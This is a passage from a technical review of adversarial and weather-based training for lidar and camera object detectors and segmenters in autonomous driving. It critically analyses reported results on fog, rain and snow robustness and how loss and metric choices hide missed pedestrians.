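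The detector was trained without any real fog data, which reflects how hard such data is to collect. Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that thick fog occurs during 0.01% of typical driving in North America.

A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box with a volume IoU of at least 0.5 for cars and 0.25 for cyclists and pedestrians. The 0.25 threshold is lenient. A pedestrian box that is 60 centimetres wide and placed 30 centimetres too far to the side has an IoU of 0.33 and still counts. The scores below are average precision at medium difficulty. The paper labels them mAP, although each covers a single class.

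| Training data | Cars, clear | Cars, fog | Cyclists, clear | Cyclists, fog | Pedestrians, clear | Pedestrians, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scans | 69.4 | 40.0 | 43.7 | 21.0 | 32.8 | 17.5 |
| Simulated fog | 30.8 | 31.9 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 10.0 |
| Adversarial scans | 68.1 | 36.3 | 42.7 | 24.8 | 32.0 | 26.0 |
| Clear scans and simulated fog | 69.7 | 43.3 | 35.7 | 18.9 | 23.8 | 24.2 |
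| Clear and adversarial scans | 72.8 | 45.1 | 39.5 | 19.9 | 31.7 | 30.4 |

Training on clear and adversarial scans together raised the detector's pedestrian score in fog from 17.5 to 30.4. This gain recovered 12.9 of the 15.3 points that the standard detector had lost in fog, a recovery fraction of 0.84. The fraction was only 0.17 for cars, and it was −0.05 for cyclists because their score in fog fell slightly. In clear weather, the combined training lowered the cyclist score by 4.2 points and raised the car score by 3.4.

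Training on a mix of simulated fog and clear scans gave recovery fractions of 0.44 for pedestrians, 0.11 for cars and −0.09 for cyclists. Training on adversarial scans did better for all three classes, by 6.2 points for pedestrians, 1.8 for cars and 1.0 for cyclists.

The comparison with simulation looks fair for the mixed training. When Hahner and colleagues trained PointRCNN with their simulation, its scores in real dense fog rose by 5.1 points for pedestrians and 3.0 for cars and stayed level for cyclists. Batten and Lomuscio's mixed training produced much the same pattern.

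Their detector trained only on simulated fog is a less useful comparison, because it did worse than the one with standard training even in fog. Hahner and colleagues drew the fog density for each training scan at random from six values, including zero (no fog), and their clear-weather score for cars hardly changed. A detector trained without any clear scans has a much harder task.

Training on adversarial scans without clear ones gave the best score for cyclists in fog, 24.8, and adding clear scans lowered it to 19.9. Batten and Lomuscio suggest that the two kinds of training have conflicting effects on the detector. When they switched from adversarial to ordinary training, performance dropped suddenly and then slowly recovered. The order and proportions of the data evidently matter a lot, but Batten and Lomuscio leave a full study of this for later.

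### Separating the ring from the shifts

Batten and Lomuscio also trained detectors with only one of the two steps. The altered versions in this table had no clear scans mixed in. The scores are for real fog at medium difficulty.

| Training data | Cars | Cyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scans | 40.0 | 21.0 | 17.5 |
| Ring only | 36.6 | 16.6 | 17.4 |
| Optimized shifts only | 34.3 | 15.0 | 26.4 |
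| Ring and optimized shifts | 36.3 | 24.8 | 26.0 |

For pedestrians, the ring alone did not improve detection, and the optimized shifts worked as well without the ring as with it. The whole gain at this difficulty therefore seems to come from the shifts, which don't simulate fog. This may be because a detector trained on shifted points can't rely on the exact outline of a person, which fog also disrupts by removing points.

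The scores at the other difficulty levels make this less certain. With optimized shifts alone, the detector scored 17.6 on easy pedestrians, 26.4 on medium ones and 25.0 on hard ones. Scores should normally fall as difficulty rises, as they do with both steps, from 27.5 to 26.0 to 22.5. The low score on easy pedestrians suggests a misprint or an unstable training run. If 17.6 is correct, the ring raised that score by about ten points. If the true value is nearer 27, the ring made little difference at easy or medium difficulty and lowered the score on hard pedestrians by 2.5 points.

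For cyclists, by contrast, each step alone lowered the score and only the combination raised it. Cars scored lower with every version than with standard training, so their improvement to 45.1 depended on mixing in clear scans. Batten and Lomuscio conclude that both steps are needed for the best results. But they didn't train a detector on clear scans plus only one of the steps, the ring or the shifts, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the score of 30.4.

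The experiment also lacks a control with random shifts of the same size. Adding random jitter to the training points takes much less compute than an attack, and it too would stop the detector from relying on exact positions. Without that comparison, the 8.9-point gain on pedestrians from the shifts can't be credited to the optimizer.

Batten and Lomuscio also tried the attack on fully simulated fog, which is closer to strict weather-adversarial training. The attempt failed, with scores in fog of 19.7 for cars and below 9 for cyclists and pedestrians. They think the task was too hard to learn in 50 passes because the simulation alters every point, while the ring affects only a small fraction.

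### Small objects need smaller attacks

Scores for pedestrians and cyclists peaked at a smaller attack budget (the size of the permitted shift) than scores for cars, and were more sensitive to changes in it. Batten and Lomuscio attribute this to the size of the objects, and add that other cars are more likely than pedestrians to be close to the scanner.

The geometry is consistent with this explanation. With a budget of 0.01, a point 30 metres ahead could move by 30 centimetres, which is half the width of a pedestrian but only a sixth of the width of a car. Shifts that large could distort a pedestrian's shape so badly that a detector can't learn much from it, while leaving a car's shape recognizable. The budget also allows larger shifts at greater distances, where a pedestrian has the fewest points.

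A single budget for all classes is therefore a compromise. A developer could instead set a separate budget for the points on each labelled object, in proportion to the object's size. Batten and Lomuscio don't say which scans they used to choose their budget of 0.001. If they used the foggy test scans, the reported scores are somewhat inflated.

### How much of the lost accuracy came back?

The recovery fraction of 0.84 is correct only if the detector would have scored 32.8 for pedestrians on the foggy scans without the fog. It probably wouldn't have, because Bijelic and colleagues recorded clear and foggy scans on different drives. In their results, a lidar detector's average precision for cars fell from 57.3 in clear weather to 25.2 in dense fog, but a camera detector's rose from 75.8 to 78.3. Fog doesn't make cars easier to see in camera images, so the foggy scenes were probably easier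 for other reasons. Bijelic and colleagues point out that scenes can get simpler in bad weather, for example because lighter traffic leaves fewer cars hidden behind others.

If the foggy scenes are easier, fog did more damage than the scores suggest, and the defence repaired a smaller share of it. For example, if the standard detector would have scored 45 for pedestrians on the same streets in clear air, fog lowered its score by 27.5 points and the recovery fraction is 0.47. This doesn't affect the gain of 12.9 points, since both detectors processed the same foggy scans.

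Batten and Lomuscio's standard detector was also surprisingly weak. It scored 17.5 for pedestrians and 40.0 for cars on a test set that is more than half light fog. With the same overlap thresholds, Hahner and colleagues' PointRCNN, trained only on clear scans from the same dataset, scored 38.4 and 45.0 in dense fog alone. Even Batten and Lomuscio's best pedestrian score, 30.4, is lower than the 38.4 that Hahner and colleagues got without any defence.

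Hahner and colleagues trained for 80 passes instead of 50, which may explain part of the difference. Mixing clear and adversarial scans may also have given the defended detector more training than the standard one, if each pass covered both versions of every scan. Some of the pedestrian gain could therefore come from extra training that the standard detector needed. Training the standard detector for longer would test this. The advantage over the detector trained with simulated fog is more certain, because that detector also trained on a mixture.

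Batten and Lomuscio report one score per method, with no repeated runs, so it is unknown how much the scores vary by chance. A gain of 12.9 points is probably too large to be chance alone, but the loss of 1.1 points for cyclists could easily be due to chance. The dense-fog scans contain only 28 cyclists, compared with 490 pedestrians and 1,186 cars, so finding one more cyclist raises recall in dense fog by 3.6 percentage points.

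### Other detectors and optimized fog

PointRCNN may benefit from this training more than some other detectors would, because training against an attack that barely works is unlikely to improve a detector much. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, attacked eight detectors by shifting points. Detectors that work on individual points, as PointRCNN does, were more vulnerable than those that first divide space into small cells. Many cell-based detectors average the points in each cell, so a gradient attack pushes all the points in a cell the same way, and a shifted point may land in a different cell and spoil the attack. Shifts of up to 7 centimetres raised the score of one cell-based detector, SECOND, by 3%.

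Hahner and colleagues' results also vary by detector. Training with their simulated fog improved the score for cars in dense fog with all five detectors they tested. For pedestrians, it helped PointRCNN most and slightly lowered the scores of PV-RCNN and Part-A². A similar test of adversarial training on several detectors would show whether the pedestrian gain holds across detectors.

A comparison with training on real bad weather would also help. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) reports that adding real snow scans to clear training data greatly improved detection in snow for all classes, and that generated snow helped most when combined with real snow. *WILD SAM* (2026) likewise found that simulated weather brought some improvement, but including real bad-weather data brought more. A few hundred real foggy scans might therefore improve detection as much as the ring and the shifts together. No training,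 however, can make a lidar detector find a pedestrian whose echoes have all vanished. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) cites heavy damage to the lidar data as a reason to use radar.

The fog in Batten and Lomuscio's test scans was not optimized to fool the detector, so the scores don't measure robustness to optimized fog. To test that, an attacker could use a simulation such as the one by Hahner and colleagues to search for the fog density and droplet reflectivity that harm the defended detector most.

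The water-mist attack by Zheng and colleagues suggests a possible local version of the test. They sprayed real mist around a parked car, which removed 57–64% of the lidar points on it, and trained a network to generate similar mist. They then added the generated mist to cars in KITTI scans, varying only its position and density. Six detectors missed between 86% and 95% of the cars they had previously detected. Zheng and colleagues also trained one detector, PV-RCNN, on misty scans, but tested it only on clean ones, so their results don't show whether the training helped against mist.

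## Training camera models against bad weather

Training on altered scans helped a lidar detector find pedestrians in real fog. A camera detector or segmenter can learn from difficult images in the same way. The developer can add weather with random settings, add norm-bounded noise optimized against the current model, or optimize the weather itself against the model, which is weather-adversarial training in the strict sense. Experiments on street scenes have tested the first two methods. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that uses the third to train a camera detector or segmenter for driving.

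A detector that has seen only clear days has a good deal to regain in real rain and snow. Mahin and colleagues measured an mAP of 0.682 for YOLO11m on clear images, 0.517 in rain and 0.516 in snow. Across their five detectors, rain lowered average precision for people by 21–27% and for cars by 6–15%. Snow lowered it by 1–11% for people and by less than 1% for cars. (Buses did worst, losing around half or more in both, but the test images contain few of them.)

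### Choosing training images with the model in view

The experiments closest to the missing one were on other tasks. Machiraju and Balasubramanian retrained steering models on optimized fog, Liu and colleagues retrained sign classifiers on generated raindrops, and *Distracting Downpour* retrained a motion estimator on random snow.

On Cityscapes, the nearest method is by Zheng, Clements and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity-Informed Augmentation for Robust Segmentation*. Their program first trains a segmenter on clean images for a while. It then alters the images in 24 ways, including colour shifts, rotations, blur and noise, and measures how mIoU falls as each alteration gets stronger. The quantity of interest is

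$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\partial\,\text{mIoU}}{\partial\,\text{KID}},$$

where KID, the kernel inception distance, measures how far the altered images have moved from the originals in the features of a neural network. The program picks the strengths at which a small change in the images costs a lot of accuracy and adds images altered by those amounts to the training. It uses the strengths that the segmenter handles worst most often, and repeats the measurement as the segmenter changes.

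The segmenter PSPNet reached an mIoU of 71.8 on Cityscapes with this method, compared with 69.9 for the strongest earlier one. For SegFormer the two methods tied at 76.3. Zheng and colleagues also report much larger gains over simple augmentation, which gave PSPNet only 35.7. That score is so low that the baseline probably trained badly.

The method needs no gradients, so it would work with any fog or rain renderer. But none of the 24 alterations simulates weather, so the results are not direct evidence about weather. The program also chooses the alterations' strengths for the whole dataset rather than finding the worst case for each image. The results do support choosing training images based on how the model performs.

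### Real and synthetic weather on BDD100K

Random weather is easier to test. In *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions*, Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues compared several sources of it for training the detector YOLOv5 to find vehicles and people. They started with the BDD100K images without fog, rain or snow, then added either BDD100K's real bad-weather images or roughly 1,000 synthetic images for each kind of weather.

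The synthetic images came from three methods. The first used the fog equation, with rain streaks or snowflakes drawn on top. The second used CycleGAN, the image translator that also produced the fog for the steering attack. The third used style transfer, which adjusts a picture until its textures resemble those of another. The test images show real severe weather and come from a separate collection called DAWN, while the clear images come from the company Udacity. The scores are mAP.

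| Training images | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bad weather | 0.482 | 0.519 | 0.506 | 0.487 |
| With real bad weather | 0.484 | 0.523 | 0.474 | 0.509 |
| With the fog equation and overlays | 0.483 | 0.515 | 0.507 | 0.496 |
| With CycleGAN weather | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.495 | 0.488 |
| With style transfer | 0.480 | 0.521 | 0.512 | 0.498 |

Training on real bad weather gave the highest score in three of the four columns, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that it works best. But it lowered the rain score by 3.2 points. Averaged over fog, rain and snow, the detector trained with real bad weather scored 0.502, slightly below the 0.504 of the detector trained without any bad weather. The one trained with style transfer scored 0.510. Each row comes from one training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

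The real images were also unlikely to help much in fog, because only 0.2% of BDD100K is foggy, which would be about 140 of its 70,000 training images.

All five detectors in the table also trained with ordinary augmentation, such as colour changes, blur and blended pairs of images. This seems to have helped more than training on bad weather. Without ordinary augmentation, the detector trained on no bad-weather images scored 0.474 in clear conditions, 0.506 in fog, 0.478 in rain and 0.472 in snow. Ordinary augmentation therefore added an average of 1.9 points in bad weather, three times as much as style transfer added on top of it.

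The clear and foggy images show different roads, and the clear score is lower than the fog score, so a recovery fraction would be meaningless. Gupta and colleagues also ran images through 17 restorers before passing them to a detector trained without bad weather. Fifteen restorers lowered the detector's mAP, and the best dehazer raised it only from 0.506 to 0.508. This agrees with the small gains from restorers on real haze.

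A car runs its detector at one confidence threshold, but mAP averages performance over many. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* criticizes most research on weather training for overlooking this, and examines whether choosing a separate threshold for each kind of weather can recover the lost recall without retraining. This would be a useful baseline. In Gupta and colleagues' fog test, ordinary augmentation raised recall from 0.704 to 0.788 while precision fell from 0.855 to 0.832. A developer might have achieved part of that trade-off just by lowering the threshold.

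### Generated fog and the cost in clear weather

Rothmeier and colleagues used the image generator Midjourney to create whole driving scenes in fog, rain and snow, and labelled the cars in 1,538 of them. They fine-tuned four detectors on 1,024 images each. Half of the images always showed clear weather. The other half were also clear images, clear images with a simple fog overlay added to some, or generated fog images. The table gives average precision for cars on real and synthetic fog from several datasets, with the clear-weather score after the slash.

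| Detector | Clear images only | With fog overlays | With generated fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.492 / 0.430 | 0.513 / 0.430 | 0.532 / 0.423 |
| FCOS | 0.410 / 0.355 | 0.414 / 0.349 | 0.421 / 0.343 |
| RetinaNet | 0.383 / 0.340 | 0.399 / 0.344 | 0.410 / 0.331 |
| SSD | 0.224 / 0.222 | 0.235 / 0.217 | 0.237 / 0.211 |

Generated fog helped every detector in fog and cost each one about a point in clear weather. The overlay is far cheaper to make, and it gave Faster R-CNN half the gain with no loss in clear weather. Overlays of snowflakes, rain streaks and drops usually made almost no difference. (FCOS lost about a third of its score after training with drops, even in clear weather, while the other three detectors were unaffected. That looks like a failed training run, and it is a reason not to read much into gaps of a point.)

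The detectors were pretrained on COCO's everyday photographs. Before fine-tuning, FCOS scored 0.448 in fog and RetinaNet 0.450, higher than either scored in the table. Fine-tuning on a small set of clear images made both worse in fog, and training on generated fog recovered only part of the loss. Rothmeier and colleagues consider the comparison unfair because COCO is so much larger, but it would still matter to a developer choosing a detector for a car.

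Faster R-CNN's scores in fog and snow rose as the share of synthetic weather images in its training data increased to 80%, then dropped sharply when all the images were synthetic.

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation*, found a similar limit for a segmenter, using fixed outdoor cameras instead of driving footage. Adding synthetic weather to half of the clean training images raised mIoU from 65.7 to 66.4, but adding it to all of them lowered the score to 64.5. Even the gain of 0.7 is doubtful, because the paper reports the same two scores for the network before and after a change to it, and both of those versions scored 59.9 on the final test.

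Segmenters have gained much more from unlabelled photographs of real fog. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) adapted a segmenter trained on clear Cityscapes images in steps, from light fog to dense, using synthetic fog and real fog from Zurich. The segmenter's mIoU rose from 34.6 to 46.8 on other foggy images from Zurich, and from 35.8 to 43.0 on 21 images of dense fog from a different collection.

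### Adversarial Defense Teacher

A detector can also learn from unlabelled foggy images if another model labels them. In *Adversarial Defense Teacher for Cross-Domain Object Detection under Poor Visibility Conditions*, Wang, Shen and Lauer (2024) use a second copy of the detector to supply the labels, and treat adaptation to fog partly as a defence against attacks. Their detector, Faster R-CNN, learns from labelled Cityscapes images and from Foggy Cityscapes images without their labels.

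Both copies, the teacher and the student, start from a detector trained on clear images. The teacher looks at a foggy image with little or no alteration, and the program keeps its boxes with a confidence above 0.8 as provisional labels. The student receives a harder version of the same image, with changes such as blur, shifted colours or missing patches, and learns to produce the same boxes. After each update, the teacher's parameters move slightly toward the student's:

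$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow 0.9996\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + 0.0004\,\theta_{\text{student}}.$$

The teacher is in effect an average of the student over its last few thousand updates, so its labels are steadier than the student's own output.

Wang and colleagues noticed that the student often produced nearly the same boxes on the altered image as on the original, which left it little to learn. They therefore add norm-bounded noise to the altered foggy image, optimized to raise the student's loss, and train the student on the attacked image.

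The attack loss covers only the places where the teacher found an object. If the teacher misses a distant pedestrian, the provisional labels treat that patch as background. An attack on the patch would push the student toward detecting an object there, and training would then teach the student to ignore the pedestrian. Leaving the background out of the attack avoids this.

A separate step for small objects enlarges the image for the teacher, so that the teacher finds more of them, and shrinks it for the student, which has to find the same objects from fewer pixels.

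These are the mAP scores at an IoU of 0.5 for fog and for a similar test of adapting a detector from day to night on BDD100K.

| Training | Foggy Cityscapes | BDD100K at night |
|---|---|---|
| Clear or daytime images only | 29.9 | 41.1 |
| Teacher and student, no attack | 49.3 | 46.0 |
| The same with adversarial noise | 52.0 | 47.2 |
| The same with noise and zooming | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| Labelled images of fog or night | 49.2 | 46.2 |

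The full method beat the previous best result on Foggy Cityscapes, 51.9, by 2.6 points. It improved on the detector trained on clear images by 24.6 points, of which the teacher and student contributed 19.4, the adversarial noise 2.7, and the zooming 2.5.

The noise seems to help, because mAP rose steadily as the program attacked a larger share of the training batches, from 49.3 with none to 51.1 with half and 52.0 with all. But Wang and colleagues didn't train a student on random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much optimizing the noise matters.

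The lead over earlier methods mostly disappears in thick fog. The score of 54.5 covers visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres together. At 150 metres alone, the method scored 51.1 and the earlier Harmonious Teacher scored 50.4. Harmonious Teacher scored higher on pedestrians at that visibility, with 52.1 against 49.4.

Wang and colleagues don't report clear-weather scores for either the adapted detector or the clear-trained detector, so the recovery fraction is unknown. The bottom row of the table can't replace the clear-weather score because it also measures performance in fog. The adapted detector probably beat that row because it learned from both clear and foggy images.

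The benchmark also makes adaptation easier than it would be on the road, because the unlabelled foggy images show the same streets as the labelled clear ones. A developer who collects images in real fog won't have a labelled clear image of the same scene for each one.

The attack adds faint noise to foggy images without changing the fog, so the result shows that adversarial noise can help a detector adapt to ordinary synthetic fog. Fog optimized against the adapted detector might still make it perform much worse.

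### Adversarial contrastive learning

Adversarial noise can also be the only addition, with no foggy images in training at all. Kotyan and Vargas (2023), in *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors*, combined it with contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent two versions of one image similarly and different images differently. For each training image, the program makes an attacked copy and computes

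$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(z,\hat{z})/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\,\text{sim}(z,z_k)/\tau}}.$$

Here $z$ is the network's list of features for the clean image, $\hat{z}$ is the list for its attacked copy, and the $z_k$ are the lists for other images. The function sim measures how similar two lists are, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is low when the attacked copy's features are similar to the original's and different from those of the other images. Training minimizes this loss together with the usual loss on both the clean and attacked versions. Kotyan and Vargas describe the algorithm for image classifiers but test it on the object detector Faster R-CNN with BDD100K.

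The detector was tested on 19 synthetic corruptions, with the results for each averaged over five strengths. None was optimized to fool the detector. The table gives mAP in per cent for some of the corruptions. The last column shows how far each detector's mAP fell from its score on clean images, first for standard training and then for adversarial contrastive learning.

| Corruption | Standard | Adversarial contrastive | Recovery fraction | Drop from own clean score |
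|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 47.9 | | |
| Fog | 33.3 | 27.2 | −0.62 | 9.8, 20.8 |
| Snow | 38.1 | 28.0 | −2.05 | 4.9, 19.9 |
| Frost on the lens | 39.0 | 46.4 | 1.83 | 4.1, 1.5 |
| Water or mud on the lens | 32.9 | 45.4 | 1.24 | 10.1, 2.5 |
| Motion blur | 21.9 | 26.5 | 0.22 | 21.1, 21.5 |
| Zoom blur | 26.7 | 32.9 | 0.38 | 16.3, 15.0 |
| Defocus | 27.9 | 37.5 | 0.63 | 15.2, 10.5 |
| Low contrast | 32.1 | 46.1 | 1.28 | 11.0, 1.8 |

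The training improved the detector's average over all 19 corruptions from 31.1 to 36.7, but made it much worse in fog and snow. A developer who looked only at the average would miss that the new detector loses twice as much accuracy in fog as the old one.

The gains against blur are also weaker than they appear. Clean mAP rose by 4.9 points, and a better detector will usually score higher on blurred images too. Motion blur lowered the new detector's mAP by 21.5 points, slightly more than it lowered the old one's. Only defocus blur did clearly less harm to the new detector.

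A gain of 4.9 points on clean images is unusual, since adversarial training more often lowers clean accuracy. The standard detector may have had less training, and Kotyan and Vargas report only one run of each detector.

They suggest that fog and snow differ most from the noise used in training and can hide small objects. But hidden objects would hurt both detectors, so this doesn't explain why the new one lost more. The low-contrast result makes the fog result even stranger, because under the scattering equation fog mainly reduces contrast. The most likely explanation is the way the benchmark renders fog. It uses the diamond-square algorithm, which produces a random cloudy texture and ignores distance. The detector may have learned to cope with faint objects but not with cloudy patterns laid over them. If so, its score in real fog could be considerably better or worse than 27.

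### Measuring the first failure

Pettersen and Zhu searched for the strength at which each detector first failed under rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightening and darkening, as well as fog. Average scores over fixed strengths don't show this point. The table gives each detector's average strength at first failure, which they call the first failure coefficient, as a percentage of full strength.

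| Detector | Rain | Snow | Brightening | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.1 | 36.5 | 100 | 71.9 |
| YOLOv11s | 40.2 | 15.1 | 25.0 | 43.5 |
| YOLOv5s | 39.4 | 19.3 | 24.0 | 43.0 |
| Detectron2 | 40.4 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 39.6 |

Nearly three quarters of Faster R-CNN's lead over YOLOv11s comes from the four lighting conditions, so the average says fairly little about weather. (Detectron2 is a software library that itself includes Faster R-CNN, so the name doesn't identify a design.)

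The snow scores have another problem. All four detectors lost confidence abruptly at the lightest snow, 2.5%, then partly regained it as the snow got heavier. Pettersen and Zhu attribute this to the program that draws the snow. A measure that stops at the first failure counts the drop but not the recovery.

The coefficient compares a detector's output in bad weather with its own output in clear weather, so a detector that labels a van as a bus in both clear weather and fog counts as perfectly robust. A high coefficient therefore needs to be read alongside the detector's clear-weather accuracy, which the study doesn't report.

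### Diminishing returns on a racetrack

Pettersen and Zhu studied training in a separate experiment, using four versions of a YOLOv5s-based detector that finds coloured cones for a student racing car. The first version was trained without images of bad weather. The second was trained on synthetic images of all seven conditions and on extra pictures of orange cones, which had been rare. The third added more synthetic images, and the fourth added real pictures of bad conditions.

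The average coefficient rose from 83.9% to 89.6% after the first round of training, then fell slightly over the later rounds. Pettersen and Zhu describe this as diminishing returns and suggest that the detectors may also have lost abilities they had before.

Sun flare and brightening account for the whole 5.7-point gain in the average. The first round raised the coefficient for sun flare from 65% to 92.5% and for brightening from 86.7% to 100%, which adds 5.8 points to the average over seven conditions. Changes in the other five roughly cancelled out. Rain and darkness improved by 2 to 5 points, fog improved for some versions and worsened for others, and snow fell from 72.4% to at best 69.7%.

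"Forgetting" is a doubtful name for the result in snow, because the later versions became less robust to snow than the starting version even though only they had trained on it. The faulty snow program may be the reason, if it also generated the training images. The extra orange cones may also be responsible, since they changed the training at the same time as the weather did. Training a version on the extra cones without the weather would separate their effects.

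## How detection and segmentation fail differently from classification

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the answer for an image from right to wrong. Detectors and segmenters give many answers per image, and an attack can make a few wrong without affecting the rest, so researchers have to decide how much damage counts as success.

Suppose a street image contains nine cars and one pedestrian, and rain hides only the pedestrian from the model. A classifier still labels the image "car", so the attack has failed. A detector loses one of its ten boxes, which leaves its average precision on this image unchanged for cars but lowers it from 1 to 0 for pedestrians. If the pedestrian covers 1,000 of the roughly 2.1 million pixels in a Cityscapes image, a segmenter can still label 99.95% of the pixels correctly, even though the pedestrian is in as much danger as in the other two cases.

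If an attack counts as successful whenever the model makes any mistake in an image, the success rate depends on how many objects the image contains. If each of ten objects has an independent 5% chance of going undetected, about 40% of images will contain a miss, and the same detector will look worse on busier streets.

*SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) adapts two attacks on classifiers to segmentation. Both attacks start from a heavily altered picture that the classifier already mislabels, then undo the changes one by one for as long as it still mislabels the picture. A segmenter rarely mislabels every pixel, so *SegPAR* sets a threshold for the share of pixels whose label must change for an attack to count as successful. Any such threshold counts all pixels equally, whether they show road or a child.

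### What a summed loss favours

An optimizer needs a single number to push up or down, so attacks on segmenters usually average the loss over all pixels:

$$L = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{(i,j)\in I} L_{ij}.$$

An attack that maximizes the classification loss summed over all pixels can miss the rain that would make a segmenter lose a pedestrian. Suppose rain at one angle raises the loss by 0.1 on each of 800,000 road pixels, and rain at another angle raises it by 5 on each of 1,000 pedestrian pixels. The total increases are 80,000 and 5,000, so the optimizer picks the first angle. That rain lowers the segmenter's confidence in "road" from 0.95 to 0.86, which changes no labels. The second angle would have lowered its confidence in "person" from 0.95 to less than 0.01, erasing the pedestrian from the output.

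The usual loss also keeps growing after a pixel is misclassified. Lowering the probability of the true class from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to the loss but doesn't change the output. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 adds only 0.4 but can flip the label. Some segmentation attacks therefore ignore pixels that the model already gets wrong.

Attacks on detectors have a similar bias toward objects with many proposals. RAP, the attack that supplied the objective for the optimized rain on KITTI, sums a loss over every proposal that overlaps a real object and has a confidence above 0.4. If a near car has 40 such proposals and a distant pedestrian has 4, the car contributes ten times as many terms. A pedestrian whose proposals all start below 0.4 contributes none, so the attack isn't optimized to hide that person.

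The rain attack in *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* targets only one correct label when it attacks a classifier. Against a detector, it keeps the rainy image with the lowest total loss over all the false targets, so it can easily select rain that displaces the boxes of nine cars over rain that hides one pedestrian.

### Aiming at one class

An attacker who cares about pedestrians can change the sum. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, did this with norm-bounded noise on Cityscapes. Their program first runs the segmenter on the clean image and writes a false target. Every pixel that the segmenter labelled "person" gets the label of the nearest pixel that isn't a person, and all the others keep their labels. It then minimizes

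$$\frac{1}{|I|}\left\{\omega\sum_{I_{\text{person}}} L_{ij} + (1-\omega)\sum_{I_{\text{rest}}} L_{ij}\right\},$$

where the losses measure the distance from the false target. At $\omega = 1$ the attack only erases people, and at $\omega = 0$ it only keeps the rest of the scene as it was. If people cover 1% of the pixels, $\omega$ has to be 0.99 before the two groups carry equal weight.

Changing one pixel's label can also interfere with changing another's. Noise that would turn one pixel into "road" may push its neighbour back toward "person", because a segmenter labels neighbouring pixels using overlapping patches of the image. Metzen and colleagues point out that an attack on a classifier doesn't have this problem, since it has essentially only one output to change. To reduce the conflict, they set the loss to zero at any pixel that already has its target label with a confidence above 0.75.

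Researchers found a single noise pattern that removed pedestrians from the label maps of images it had not been optimized on and left most other labels unchanged. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a cruder pattern that works across many images. It removed pedestrians and cars in every example shown, but the resulting label maps didn't look like a plausible street.

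Weighting the foreground can make an attack stronger overall. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that noise optimized only on foreground pixels did more harm than noise optimized on the whole image. The test used PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs in which most pixels are background. The paper's formula treats every class except class 0 as foreground. Class 0 is road in the standard Cityscapes numbering, so the same rule would give sky and buildings as much weight as people.

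Weather gives an attacker much less room to single out one class, because the same few settings affect everything in view. Uniform fog dense enough to hide a pedestrian also fades the cars at that distance. But with a blur, the choice of target can change the result. Suppose a street has one pedestrian, 10 pixels wide and 25 tall, and several distant cars seen from the side, each 36 pixels wide and 12 tall. A 15-pixel vertical blur leaves no row of a car at full contrast, but it leaves 11 of the pedestrian's 25 rows at full contrast. A 15-pixel horizontal blur leaves 22 of a car's 36 columns at full contrast and none of the pedestrian's. A search that adds up the damage over all objects will tend to return the vertical blur, while a search aimed at people will tend to return the horizontal one.

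### One person found and five missed

The usual scores have the same bias as the usual losses. Suppose a Cityscapes image shows one person close to the car, covering 30,000 pixels, and five distant people covering 300 pixels each. The segmenter labels all five distant people as building and gets everything else right.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | (2,097,152 − 1,500) / 2,097,152 | 99.93% |
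| IoU for "person" | 30,000 / (30,000 + 1,500) | 95.2% |
| Share of people found | 1 / 6 | 16.7% |

Averaging over the 19 Cityscapes classes dilutes the error further. The five missing people lower mIoU by about a quarter of a point, which is less than the difference between two training runs of the same model.

If the segmenter instead found the five distant people and missed the near one, the IoU for "person" would be 4.8% and the share of people found would be 83%. Missing the near person is the more urgent failure for a car that has to brake, so the share of people found isn't a complete measure of danger either. A developer needs both figures, preferably split by distance.

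A detector's average precision is closer to the bottom row of the table, because each person who meets the benchmark's minimum height counts once, whatever their size. A detector that found only the near person would have an average precision of about 0.17 on this image.

### Class-wise and image-wise scores

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) showed that this bias can hide a defence's failure. The paper tested norm-bounded noise, not weather, and compared two ways of calculating mIoU. The usual, class-wise version adds up each class's pixels over the whole test set before calculating its IoU. Its image-wise version calculates the IoU for each image and then averages the results.

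If the near person from the example is in one image and the five distant people are in another, the class-wise IoU for "person" is still 95.2%. But the image-wise score is the average of 100% and 0%, or 50%.

The researchers attacked each test image with ten methods, all limited to 8 steps out of 255, and kept the result that did the most damage. One of the segmenters, SEA-AT-Tiny, had trained entirely on attacked images. These are its mIoU scores on PASCAL VOC, in per cent:

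| Score | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Class-wise | 72.1 | 32.8 |
| Image-wise | 74.1 | 13.2 |
| Class-wise, without background pixels | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| Image-wise, without background pixels | 42.3 | 7.3 |

Under attack, the segmenter kept 45% of its clean performance on the class-wise score and 18% on the image-wise score. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that the training led the model to preserve large objects at the expense of small ones. Their example pictures fit this explanation, since the attack erased small birds completely but left much of a large bird in place.

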